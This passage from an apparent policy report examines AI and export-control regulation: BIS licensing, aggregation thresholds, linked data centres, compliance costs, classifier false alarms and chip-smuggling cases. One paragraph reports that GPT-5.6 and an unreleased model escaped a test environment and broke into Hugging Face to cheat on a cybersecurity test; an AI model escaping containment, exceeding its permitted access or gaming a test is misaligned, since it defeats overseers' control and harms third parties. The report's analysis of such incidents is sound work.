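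CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the release, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying that companies alone decide when to release their models and that the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing.

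The official had a point formally, because Commerce had not sent OpenAI a letter like Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models in one evening. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. His remark supports the view that the process is voluntary only in name, which appears both in the Center for American Progress's analysis and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

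The limit on GPT-5.6 was much easier to carry out than the order against Anthropic. It applied before launch and restricted access to a short list of organisations, so OpenAI did not have to take the model away from anyone or ask about nationality. But an informal request gives a company no decision to appeal, and a customer left off the list has even less to challenge.

Neither approach covers what a developer does with its own models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 and an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without being told to. According to Spencer Fane, the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Restricting customers could not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved.

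## Splitting a controlled thing into uncontrolled parts

Suppose a rule requires a licence for anything above a threshold, T. A buyer who wants 1.5T can place three orders of 0.5T each, and no single order needs a licence even though the total does. An aggregation rule adds the orders together before comparing them with T. Its drafters have to define which orders count together, such as orders one buyer places in the same year or orders for goods that someone connects after delivery. Enforcers then have to find out whether a set of orders meets that definition. If the orders went to sellers in three countries, even a clear rule may be useless because nobody enforcing it has all three invoices.

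### A gun shipped as pipes

In the late 1980s Iraq was building an enormous gun designed by the engineer Gerald Bull, with a barrel about a metre across. It ordered the barrel from British firms as sections of steel tube. In June 1988 one of them, Walter Somers, asked the Department of Trade and Industry whether it needed a licence to send metal tubes to Bull's company in Belgium. In July another firm, Sheffield Forgemasters, asked about tubes for Iraq that were supposedly for making polyethylene, and in August Walter Somers asked about the same contract. According to the government's statement in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, officials used the information they had and decided that no licences were needed.

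On 10 April 1990 customs officers at Teesport stopped eight large tubes on their way to Iraq. Experts from the Ministry of Defence concluded that the tubes were parts of a gun larger than any seen before. Another 44 pieces had already left the country, but the government said Iraq could not complete the gun without the last eight. The Christian Science Monitor's *London at Odds Over Attempted Iraqi Gun Run* reports that trade officials at first insisted the tubes could not be a gun.

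The trade department had dealt with both firms, so it had much of the information in one place. Opposition peers asked why it had not become suspicious when it saw the name of Bull's company. The minister, Lord Strathclyde, replied that the need for a licence depended on the item and not necessarily on the end user. But he said the department would have required licences, and refused them, if it had known what the tubes were for. Hal Miller, a Conservative MP, said that in 1988 he had passed on Walter Somers' doubts to officials. The trade secretary maintained in a written answer in Hansard that December that his department first learned of the contracts' military implications in April 1990.

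Officials therefore needed more than enquiries. Someone had to recognise what the tubes would make together, which was hard to tell from any single tube. Other governments had even less information, because factories in Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland made further components, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also reports that British customs acted on an anonymous tip.

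Splitting the work also made guilt harder to prove. The manufacturers said they thought the tubes were for an oil pipe. Customs charged two men, but The Independent reports that the attorney general found too little evidence to prosecute.

### Orders under a value limit

When the threshold is a sum of money, aggregation is much simpler. The EAR let exporters send certain listed goods to many countries without a licence, up to a dollar limit for each list entry. If the limit is $5,000, an exporter may not split a $9,000 order into two orders of $4,500, and the buyer and seller may not adjust their orders to fit the limit. A customer may also buy no more than 12 times the limit, here $60,000, under one entry in a calendar year without a licence, even if the goods pass through several middlemen.

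The ban on splitting depends on intent. A repair shop that needs $4,500 of parts every month can buy them, while a company that wants $9,000 of parts at once and disguises the purchase as smaller orders breaks the rule. The annual cap applies to both, so officials can enforce it without proving intent. But it also allows a customer willing to spread its purchases over the year to buy 12 times the limit for one order.

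An exporter can compare the cap with its own sales, but it does not know what the customer has bought elsewhere. Officials may not know either. According to eCFR, exporters generally do not have to file an electronic record for goods worth $2,500 or less under one commodity code, so the government may have no records of the smallest orders to add up.

A company can also get under a threshold by undervaluing a part, for example to keep the American share of a foreign-made product's value low enough to escape the EAR. In March 2026 BIS fined the thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR $1 million in a case involving errors in calculating this share. According to *Penalties Issued for Export Violations*, BIS alleged that the company had set its prices partly to lower the American share. *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) warns exporters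 to use fair market value, because BIS can treat engineered prices as evasion. The evidence in such a case is in one company's accounts, so investigators do not have to connect strangers to each other.

### Supercomputers and clusters

Computers are harder to count because a buyer can combine them after delivery. In the 1990s the United States measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, was 7,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the president raised it to 28,000, slightly above the 26,000 that officials expected from the next widely sold computers with eight processors.

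By then, engineers had connected ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO concluded in December 2000 that controlling individual machines was ineffective. Clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, and some of the necessary software was free online. An Indian computing centre on the Entity List was already advertising its own cluster design.

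GAO warned that multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines overstates their combined performance, because the machines spend time distributing work and exchanging results. Some problems cannot be divided among separate computers, so a control on the most specialised supercomputers could still have some effect. Industry experts put the market for those supercomputers at about 300 machines a year.

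GAO described a dozen alternatives, most of which did not deal with clustering. Officials could have rated a computer by how many processors it could hold, so that a machine with one processor and three empty slots counted as having four. But buyers could still have connected several such machines after delivery without the government noticing. Controls on networking equipment would have failed because factories around the world made it. Remote monitoring needed the buyer's cooperation and could not show what a computer was being used for. Computer companies also feared that lawful customers would object to the loss of privacy.

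In 1998 GAO suggested controlling computers according to the highest performance a buyer could expand them to, but the Commerce and Defense departments never examined the idea. The government kept raising the limit instead. GAO noted that the president, in his January 2001 report, accepted that clusters would make computing power more widely available. According to GAO, the government raised the limit a year later from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, almost seven times the August 2000 level. By 2006 the government had also changed the unit to weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). A better unit could make ratings fairer, but officials could not use it to determine which machines a buyer had connected.

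### The "linked data centers" clause

BIS's remote-access rule applies its threshold of 12 million TPP to the combined total of several "linked data centers", in an attempt to count the cluster as a whole. Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked if a network lets them pool their resources, divide up work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one.

Nvidia's H100 has the same TPP as the H200, about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to about 15,800 per chip.

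| Chips rented to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s at one site | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 at each of two separate sites | 7.9 million at each | No |
| 500 at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 300 for each of three unrelated customers at one site | 14.2 million in total, 4.7 million each | Depends on how BIS reads the rule |

The last row reflects an ambiguity in how people describe the rule. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power supplied to "companies" from the covered countries, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". BIS uses both forms in its introduction to the rule. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a data centre could serve a dozen small Chinese companies without a licence, and officials would have to check that the companies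 were independent. If it applies to all of them together, three honest start-ups could need a licence because they happened to use the same data centre.

The definition of a link is also open to argument. Two sites might back up each other's data without sharing work. If a link requires all three functions in Morrison Foerster's description, an operator could avoid aggregation by switching one of them off. The word "and" caused years of similar trouble in the definition of "use" for deemed exports. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. It also regards the aggregation method as a key subject for comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

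Separating two sites makes it harder for a customer to train one large model, because the chips normally have to exchange data constantly. It is much less of a problem for running a finished model, since each site can answer different users. BIS says it is worried about both training and running advanced models, but the clause is much better suited to restricting training. Even for training, separation may become less of a problem. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method in which distant groups of chips exchanged data about 500 times less often than usual.

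### Evidence of a link

A regulator could look for evidence of a link in contracts, invoices, leases for cables between the sites, or the amount of data sent between them. The operator has most of these records, and if it owns both sites, it can hardly claim not to know that they share work. But a customer could rent 500 chips in Malaysia from one company and 500 in Norway from another, and connect them with its own software. Each operator would then see a customer well below the threshold. It is unclear whether the clause covers a link that only the customer knows about. The rule also requires the exporter to have knowledge of the link, which it rarely would.

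Sometimes the evidence becomes public for unrelated reasons. The British data-centre company Nscale rented more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway to a Singapore company called Spring. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) identifies Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary that provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, though a supporting document named Spring as a significant customer. A private company with no plans for such a listing might have disclosed nothing. At Nvidia's published speeds, 2,000 B200s run at about six times the threshold, so they would exceed it without a link.

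BIS could get more systematic evidence by requiring operators to report smaller rentals, for example anything above 3 million TPP, without requiring a licence for them. American law had a similar rule for computers in 2000, when exporters to the more sensitive countries had to notify the Commerce Department of sales above 12,500 MTOPS, while the upper licensing limit was 20,000. Officials could see some of the trade just below the limit until the government set both levels at 28,000. A reporting requirement would reveal the two 500-chip rentals, but it would also give BIS a list of lawful customers and their computing needs. Foreign operators and their governments may not want to share that information.

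BIS will need those governments' help to inspect data centres abroad. It threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which may persuade some of them to look more closely.

Ownership is easier to prove than a network connection. The AI Diffusion Rule relied on ownership in a programme for trusted data-centre companies, some of which could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside certain countries. The rule's text on CustomsMobile counts chips owned by a company's parents and subsidiaries, and officials could check most of that from company registers. But an ownership test misses unrelated companies that share computing power by contract.

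### Adding up a model's training

A model rule has the same problem if it applies to each training run separately. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and finishes with 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning. Each stage is below 10^26, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's SB 53 covers this model because the law includes the later stages in the total, and New York's amended law has nearly the same test.

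The EU's AI Act also uses cumulative compute. According to its preamble, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. A single developer can calculate this total from its own records, and a regulator can ask to see them.

The records are scattered when several firms modify the same model in turn. If three firms each add 30 percent of the original training compute, none crosses the one-third cutoff in the EU's guidance on modified models, although together they add 90 percent. The guidance lets a firm that cannot find or estimate the original figure use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This helps the firm classify its own work, but an official who wanted the total would still have to trace the model's history through all three firms.

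Distillation causes a deeper problem, because total compute does not reflect the abilities a smaller model may gain from training on a larger one's output. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, that it processes. A model with a trillion parameters would use about 2 × 10^22 operations to write 10 billion tokens of training material, which is 0.2 percent of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A smaller model trained on this material may acquire some abilities that the larger one needed 10^26 operations to learn, but counting the operations used to write the material adds little to the smaller model's total.

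A legislature could count the larger model's training compute toward the distilled model's total, but then a simple spam filter trained on the larger model's answers might count as a frontier model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was more moderate. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That would work reasonably well when a company distills its own models, because it has the records and little reason to hide them, but a company that has secretly distilled a rival's model is unlikely to report it.

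### Services from several suppliers

When rules attach to deployments, the parts are often different products. The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate job applicants as high-risk, but it exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. One firm's software for putting CVs into a standard format could qualify for the exemption, and so could another firm's tool for checking them for a required licence. If an employer connects both to a general chatbot that writes a recommendation, the combination may evaluate applicants in the way the Act meant to regulate.

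This resembles the supergun, except that the employer usually has no reason to hide what it has assembled. It has a contract with every supplier and can describe the whole process to an inspector. The law can therefore put the main duty on whoever combines the parts, much as Article 25 of the Act does when a company changes a system's purpose. The suppliers must then provide information about their own products but need not investigate one another.

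Data centres often divide their work among companies in a similar way. In guidance on its programme for trusted data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, provide the digital security and use the computing power. It told the owner of the chips to apply. Making one company responsible avoids five overlapping applications, but that company must be able to get the information it needs from the other four.

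### Requests, accounts and providers

People can split harmful work into innocuous requests or spread it across accounts or providers. AI companies have published figures on distillation by competitors, which uses many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic said it had improved its detection and account checks and shared technical information with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models and said it had strengthened its protections.

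Anthropic could find the pattern because it could compare accounts on its own service. The campaign's size also made the pattern easier to find. Even if the developers had divided the 16 million exchanges equally among five AI companies, each would have received 3.2 million. The man who broke into the clinic needed only an afternoon's worth of questions, so there was far less to find even before he divided them.

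If he used two coding assistants that ran on the same model, the model's developer would receive all his questions, but through two app firms' accounts, and might not know that one man had asked them. The developer could connect them only if the app firms passed on something that identified him, such as a phone number. If the second assistant used another company's model, the two developers would also have to compare their records. Nobody could connect the questions he asked a model he had downloaded and ran himself.

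Under certain conditions, American law already protects banks from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering. AI companies could similarly share details of accounts they have found suspicious. This would make it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere, but a user wrongly flagged by one company might lose access to all of them. It would also do little about a plan made up entirely of harmless-looking requests, because no company would have flagged them. To find such a plan, companies would have to keep and compare conversations that nobody had reason to suspect. Those would include people's medical worries and legal problems, and a single leak could expose them.

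A regulator can therefore see the whole most easily at the model level, at least while one developer does most of the training. It can check the total against the developer's records without reading anybody's conversations, and the main drawback is the risk to trade secrets. For deployments, the company that combines the parts can usually describe the whole, if willing. Enforcing a rule on single actions requires the most personal information and still leaves gaps between providers. Adding up requests within one service makes sense because the company already has the data, but sharing ordinary conversations between companies would be hard to justify, except perhaps for the most serious harms. In the clinic case, the clinic might find more evidence of the attack in its own server logs than in any one app firm's records, and it could search those logs without seeing what anyone else had asked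 a chatbot.

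## What each approach costs to run

Checking models, customers or conversations costs money. A regulator pays its staff, and companies pay for forms, lawyers and record-keeping. People who have done nothing wrong also lose time or business, as when an engineer's export licence arrives after her customer has bought from a competitor. In export control, these losses may be larger than the other costs, though they don't appear in any budget.

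### Licensing in 2025 and 2026

BIS processed 30,500 licence applications in 2025, or about 120 per working day. It was faster in fiscal 2023. According to Marine Link, it processed 37,943 applications that year in an average of 38 days and refused 2 percent. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS approved 85 percent that year. BIS can also return an application without a decision, for example because it is incomplete or the exporter needs no licence.

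BIS therefore handled about 50 applications for each one it refused. Reviewing the other 49 may still have been useful, because officials can attach conditions to a licence, and some exporters don't apply for a sale they expect BIS to block.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) points out that its 2025 average of 62 days per application was well below the 90-day legal limit, even though a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. But that average covers only the applications it finished, and an agency can report a shorter average by setting its hardest cases aside. In July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter from its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asking BIS how many applications it had received as well as how many it had processed. She noted that the 2025 total was 20 percent below the average for 2019 to 2023.

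Exporters describe much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, surveyed 31 technology exporters in early 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 54 percent said they had lost business because of delays. Trade associations distributed the survey and unhappy firms had more reason to reply, so these figures probably overstate the delay for exporters in general. They also combine sales to China, which may deserve a slow review, with sales to allies. But reviews of chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan still averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data from the chip industry's trade association reported by Transport Topics.

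Among the firms that told CSIS the value of their delayed exports, 76 percent had more than $10 million on hold, and one had $600 million. BIS's entire budget for fiscal 2026 was $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Even though these sales are delayed rather than lost, a few stuck orders can matter more to the economy than the reviewers' salaries. Several firms had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to find out where an application stood, which a small exporter could hardly afford. A fifth of respondents were reorganising their business to avoid items covered by certain control list entries.

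Staffing explains part of the backlog. GAO found that the licensing arm had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while enforcement grew from 171 to 247. BIS had not made a long-term plan for its whole workforce since 2016. The government now wants to expand BIS, mainly in enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to increase enforcement from 299 positions to 669 and its funding from $122 million to $301 million. The licensing arm would get 38 more engineers and technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement cases. In total, BIS wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

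Adding reviewers would not resolve every application. Several firms told CSIS that BIS was holding licences for China at the last stage until its leaders settled their policy. Some decisions have also become harder. Under the January 2026 policy, a company seeking to sell advanced chips to China must show that the order will not take factory capacity away from American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). A licensing officer needs knowledge of the world's chip factories to judge that claim, whereas a chip's speed is listed on its specification sheet.

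Companies also need help to comply. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. BIS reports that it answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before. Both can be true, because exporters ask more questions when rules change often and officials explain them less.

Comparisons with Europe are rough. The EU recorded 487 refusals in 2024 and the US roughly 760 in fiscal 2023, but 27 national authorities share the work in Europe. Exporters told CSIS that most allied governments finish a review within 60 days. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* reports that licensing missed its published targets that year, partly because officials were moving to a new digital system.

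### Permissions that cover many shipments

Licensing would be far slower if BIS had to decide on every export of a listed item. Licence exceptions save it a great deal of work by letting exporters judge for themselves whether a shipment qualifies, but BIS then learns of a mistake only after the goods have gone. The AI Diffusion Rule had one exception for small amounts of computing power, which let a buyer in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, and another for chips still in production. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept the manufacturing exception and removed several others.

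The EU's equivalents are general export authorisations. One lets any exporter in the EU send most listed goods to close partners, including the United States and Japan, after registering with its national authority. Another covers software and technology that a company sends to its own subsidiaries in certain countries.

A validated end user is a buyer that the government has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship it agreed items without separate licences. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed three chipmakers' factories in China from this programme, including factories belonging to the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that the change would bring in 1,000 more licence applications a year. The three approvals had therefore been saving BIS work equal to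 about 3 percent of its present workload.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the programme a loophole, partly because no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. But at the end of 2025, Reuters reported that the US government had given Samsung and SK Hynix annual approvals for 2026, which also avoided a decision on every shipment.

BIS extended the idea to data centres in October 2024. Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out what an applicant must provide:

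- a list of current and likely customers, and any dealings with companies on government blacklists
- plans for physical security, cybersecurity, staff access and logging
- an account of how much computing power each use needs
- details of its network, suppliers and export-control training

The applicant's government must also assure the US government that the chips will be used safely. An approved data centre has to accept inspections and report every six months on its chips, its customers and how they use the computing power. It cannot pass the chips to another company, even in the same country.

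BIS expected ten applications and allowed about half an hour of paperwork for each, as for an ordinary licence, or about five hours in total. A company could not write a cybersecurity plan in half an hour, so official burden estimates like this one are a poor guide to the real cost of compliance. The long list of documents also favours large companies, which already have most of them.

### Vetted access to AI models

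AI developers have begun to vet customers in a similar way. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave its first Mythos model to about a dozen large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and in April said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals can verify their identity, and employers can apply for whole teams, to get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. The first release of GPT-5.6 went to only about 20 companies.

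A short list of organisations is cheap to administer and allows careful vetting of each one, but it excludes most of the people who could use the model for good, including the technician at a small clinic. An identity check takes minutes instead of weeks, so it can include him, but it proves much less. The man who broke into the clinic could have passed one under his own name, although he might have hesitated if the company knew who he was.

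Either way, the developer approves a customer once and then relaxes its checks on thousands of that customer's requests. It still needs logs, since a vetted employee can turn dishonest or lose a password. The government could spread the cost more fairly than BIS has with data centres, for example by letting a hospital association vouch for its members.

### How the number of decisions grows

By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. OpenAI said in January 2024 that its users had made more than 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT, and by mid-2025 ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. The table below illustrates what a regulator would need if its own staff reviewed all of them. The workloads are assumptions, and each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

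| What the rule attaches to | Decisions a year | Time for each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 40 | 1,000 hours | 25 |
| Deployments | 20,000 | 10 hours | 125 |
| Actions | 365 billion (1 billion a day) | 1 second | About 63,000 |

An agency with a licensing staff the size of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) could review both models and deployments, but not individual actions, even if it spent only one second on each. One second is too short to read most prompts.

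The figure for deployments depends heavily on what counts as a deployment. If each of the 3 million custom chatbots needed a ten-hour review, the regulator would need nearly 19,000 people. The number of models can also grow quickly if the law treats every modified copy as a new model. Hugging Face listed more than 2 million models in 2025. Drafters therefore need a cutoff for both deployments and models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" for deciding whom a policy covers. It recommends that legislators be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set.

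### Estimates for AI laws

The best-known cost estimates for the EU's AI Act date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted it. The European Commission estimated that a company supplying an average high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. A business using such a system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

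The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the think tank CEPS, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, objected that this estimate applied the compliance cost of high-risk systems to all AI spending, when the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. They also pointed out that many companies already did some of what the Act would require.

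The Commission had a reason to estimate a low cost for its proposal, and the Center a high one. Neither estimate could include the duties on general-purpose models, because legislators added those later. The dispute still shows how much the cost of a use rule depends on the share of systems it covers.

In 2025, California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions, and its staff estimated that this would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. About 90 percent of the businesses that the earlier draft covered would no longer have to comply. Narrowing a definition can therefore make a deployment rule much less expensive, but it also leaves some decisions unregulated.

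The nearest official American estimate of what model rules cost comes from a reporting requirement that BIS proposed in September 2024 and never adopted. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report on their largest models and computing clusters, and estimated that this would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the cost would be small compared with that of a training run, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars. But the proposal covered only reporting, and testing a model for dangerous abilities costs far more than describing the tests.

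The costs of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are less well studied. If a company just above their $500 million revenue threshold spent $5 million a year on compliance, that would be about 1 percent of its revenue. The bigger risk for developers is that all 50 states will require different reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that states harmonise their rules for this reason. New York copied much of California's text, so a company should be able to reuse most of its compliance work.

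### A million false alarms a day

Software would screen the prompts and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers, who would still have a great deal of work. Suppose a service receives 1 billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A very good filter might catch 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then receive about 1 million harmless requests a day along with 990 harmful ones.

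It catches 990 harmful requests and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,999,000 requests, or about 1 million. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,001,000 alerts, of which roughly one in 1,000 is real. If each alert takes a minute to review, the company needs about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. Each reviewer would read 480 alerts per shift and find a real one about every two days. Reviewers would soon expect every alert to be false, much as users of a coding agent come to approve nearly all of its permission requests.

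With ten times as many harmful requests, 99 percent of the alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be real in the original example, the filter could wrongly flag only one harmless request in a million.

A company the size of OpenAI could pay 2,100 reviewers. A small app firm with 1 million requests a day would get about 1,000 false alerts for each real one. Reviewing the alerts would take two people full time, a fifth of the staff at a ten-person company. The firm would also see too little misuse to train a good filter of its own. If the law requires checks on individual requests, it should usually put that duty on the developer that runs the model, because the developer can build one filter for all the apps that use the model. The app firm can still help by telling the developer what kind of work its customers do.

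A government agency could not take over reviewing the alerts. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023. An AI service that forwarded every alert in the example to the agency would exceed that number in five days.

Developers can reply that software can do most of this work without people, and existing technology supports that claim. Anthropic's first published version of its constitutional classifiers, which look for help with dangerous weapons, added about 24 percent to the computing cost of running a model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. In January 2026 the company reported a version that added about 1 percent to the cost and refused 0.05 percent. Developers can also send the first filter's alerts to a second one. If the second filter were equally good and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 980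 real alerts and 1,000 false ones would remain, which a dozen people could read in a morning.

In practice, two filters tend to make some of the same mistakes. Both may flag the clinic technician's questions, for example. When software blocks requests without human review, the burden of a false alarm falls on the person it refused. At a false alarm rate of 0.05 percent, a service with 1 billion requests a day turns away 500,000 harmless ones, some of them from doctors or engineers with work to finish.

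If 1 percent of the million people wrongly flagged in the example appealed, and each appeal took 15 minutes, the company would need more than 300 people to hear them. It could save that money by refusing appeals, but then a virologist might lose access to a tool she depends on without learning why. To decide an appeal properly, a reviewer has to read the conversation and perhaps ask who the user is and how they planned to use the answer. The company must also keep conversations, even very private ones, long enough for users to appeal.

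These costs depend as much on how a developer responds to an alert as on how accurate the filter is. The developer can let a less capable model answer a doubtful question, or ask the user to verify her identity, and a mistake then wastes a few minutes of the user's time. Closing her account or reporting her to the police on the same evidence would be indefensible when 999 alerts in 1,000 are false. A law that requires automatic checks could allow mild responses to a single alert and require human review before more severe ones.

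## Which rules have held up in enforcement

A list of enforcement cases covers only the violations that officials found, so it leaves out undetected smuggling and sales that companies dropped for fear of a penalty. A rule without cases is even harder to judge, because people may be obeying it or ignoring it. The deemed export rule, for example, has led to very few prosecutions, and the committee that reviewed it in 2007 suspected that many employers did not know about it. The AI Diffusion Rule led to none because BIS never enforced it.

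Penalty totals can mislead too, since one case can dominate a year. Peters (2026), who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress that his office received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. That year, BIS penalized one company, the chip-design software maker Cadence, $95 million. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department announced an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties over the Biden administration, without explaining the comparison. They almost certainly did not mean totals, because BIS fined Seagate alone $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that is $5.4 billion.

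### Prosecutions for smuggling chips

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send China more than $300 million worth of servers containing controlled chips. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, with Kuala Lumpur as the delivery address. Prosecutors say that one of his partners in the scheme later told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them.

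These are allegations, but they show what prosecutors have to prove. A specification sheet is enough to show that the servers needed a licence for China, but to show where the servers went, prosecutors need shipping papers, witnesses and bank records, such as records of the $176 million that two Malaysia-based shipping companies allegedly paid Lui's firm in ten months.

A larger case, from March 2026, involves a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other men. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion in servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. When the manufacturer came to audit the buyer that August, the conspirators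 allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection, they allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them.

Inspectors can count chips, but if the allegations are true, a count alone would have been useless here. They would have had to switch on some of the machines.

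Sellers sometimes discover a smuggling scheme before anything leaves the country. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* announces charges against three men accused of trying to buy chips for China through Thailand. The Daily Signal reports that they tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170 million, and that Nvidia and Supermicro alerted the authorities. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces a Florida case with four defendants and a front company that called itself a realtor. A seller might have stopped that scheme too by asking why a realtor wanted data-centre chips.

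Between the start of the current administration and November 2026, the Department of Justice charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Some cases have led to convictions. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes one such case, in which a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

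### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the diversion alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then subtracts for allegations that may be false and adds for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gives a median of about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both.

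The first method depends heavily on a guess about detection. Epoch AI's median assumption is that authorities and journalists find 25 percent of smuggled chips, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 282,000 chips were in fact smuggled, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of about 350,000, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million. The starting figure is also uncertain. About 250,000 of the 282,000 come from the Supermicro case and the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and the smuggling in both was still only alleged when Epoch AI published its estimate.

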